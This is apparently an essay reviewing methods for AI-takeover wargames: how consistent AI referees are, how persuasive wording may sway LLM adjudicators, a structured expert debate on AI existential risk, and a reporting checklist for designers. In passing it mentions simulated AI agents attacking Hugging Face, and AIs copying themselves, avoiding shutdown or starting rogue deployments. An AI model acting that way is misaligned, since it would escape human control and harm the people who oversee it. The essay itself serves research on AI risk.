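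The referee has at least as much influence as any player. Epstein cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls referees "dominant players" because they control the reality that everyone else sees. To measure this influence, Epstein took 378 moves from the nine games and had AI referees judge them again by two methods, with every die roll kept the same. One method required the referee to start from the difficulty in the rulebook and explain any adjustment, while the other let the referee set the difficulty freely.

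When the same AI judged the same moves twice, 3–6% of the outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook, compared with 14–16% if it judged freely. Switching between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro added only about three percentage points to the share that changed, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful moves rose by only eight and the success rate barely changed.

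Whether this matters depends on how many rulings a finding rests on. In six of the nine original games, a new generation of AI agents took up the work of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. This finding rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it happened changed every time the same referee judged again. In all nine games, the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents. That finding rested on 190 rulings, and only one repeated test changed it, in a single game.

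The AI referees' output gave little indication of which rulings were fragile. None of the 1,511 individual rulings included a statement of uncertainty, and rulings on which panel members disagreed widely were no more likely than others to differ from the rulebook's. Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he tested games from his own organisation. It also measures whether the referees are consistent, not whether they are right, and a rulebook that let every takeover succeed would be perfectly consistent. This supports the argument in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that computerising a wargame doesn't necessarily make it more rigorous.

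A takeover game also needs a referee that players can't sway with clever wording. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) proposes a suitable test, in which a language model decides whether an action in a role-playing game needs a dice roll. The player describes the action neutrally or uses an appeal to authority, pseudo-logic or an omission. If wording alone could win a move, the AI's player could gain by persuading the referee, although the game was meant to show whether the AI could persuade officials.

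### Asking opponents what would change their minds

More runs won't settle a dispute between people who reject each other's assumptions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a structured debate for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, debated and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

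The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They differed more about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

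One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. METR's 2026 judgement that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it.

The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, so a longer and more careful takeover story would probably not have persuaded them, though a demonstration might have. But either side can make the other's view look improbable by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. A commenter on the study pointed out that the worried group's own summary began by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If safety required five things, each 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of safety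 would be only about 17%.

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't know how its questions were correlated, and the calculation with three routes to takeover has the same weakness. The two medians are also not a poll of experts, because staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants. The method is still useful to scenario writers. They could ask a critic to name the first step he rejects, then agree with him on what evidence would change either side's mind.

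### A reporting checklist for designers

A game's designers could answer most of these points from records they already have. Several of the points come from the "adjudication statement" that Epstein wants published for every AI-judged exercise. The debriefing questions are based on *The Debriefing of Research Games*, in which van den Hoogen, Lo and Meijer argue that a debriefing should cover a game's internal and external validity and its reliability.

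- State before the first run what the exercise is for, and whether it is meant to estimate a probability.
- Publish the script and the rules, and mark every event that players could not prevent.
- Give the AI's goals in each game, and report takeover rates separately for each kind of goal.
- Explain how you found the players, and what they believed about AI takeover before they played.
- Name the referee and say how far rulings could depart from the rules. For an AI referee, add the exact version and settings.
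- Record the reason for each ruling, and compare how often moves succeeded with the odds the players claimed.
- Say how many rulings each main finding rests on, and how many change when someone judges the same moves again.
- List every run with its ending, including the dull ones and those that broke down.
- Ask players afterwards which events they found implausible, whether real officials would have acted as they did, and what might have ended the game differently.
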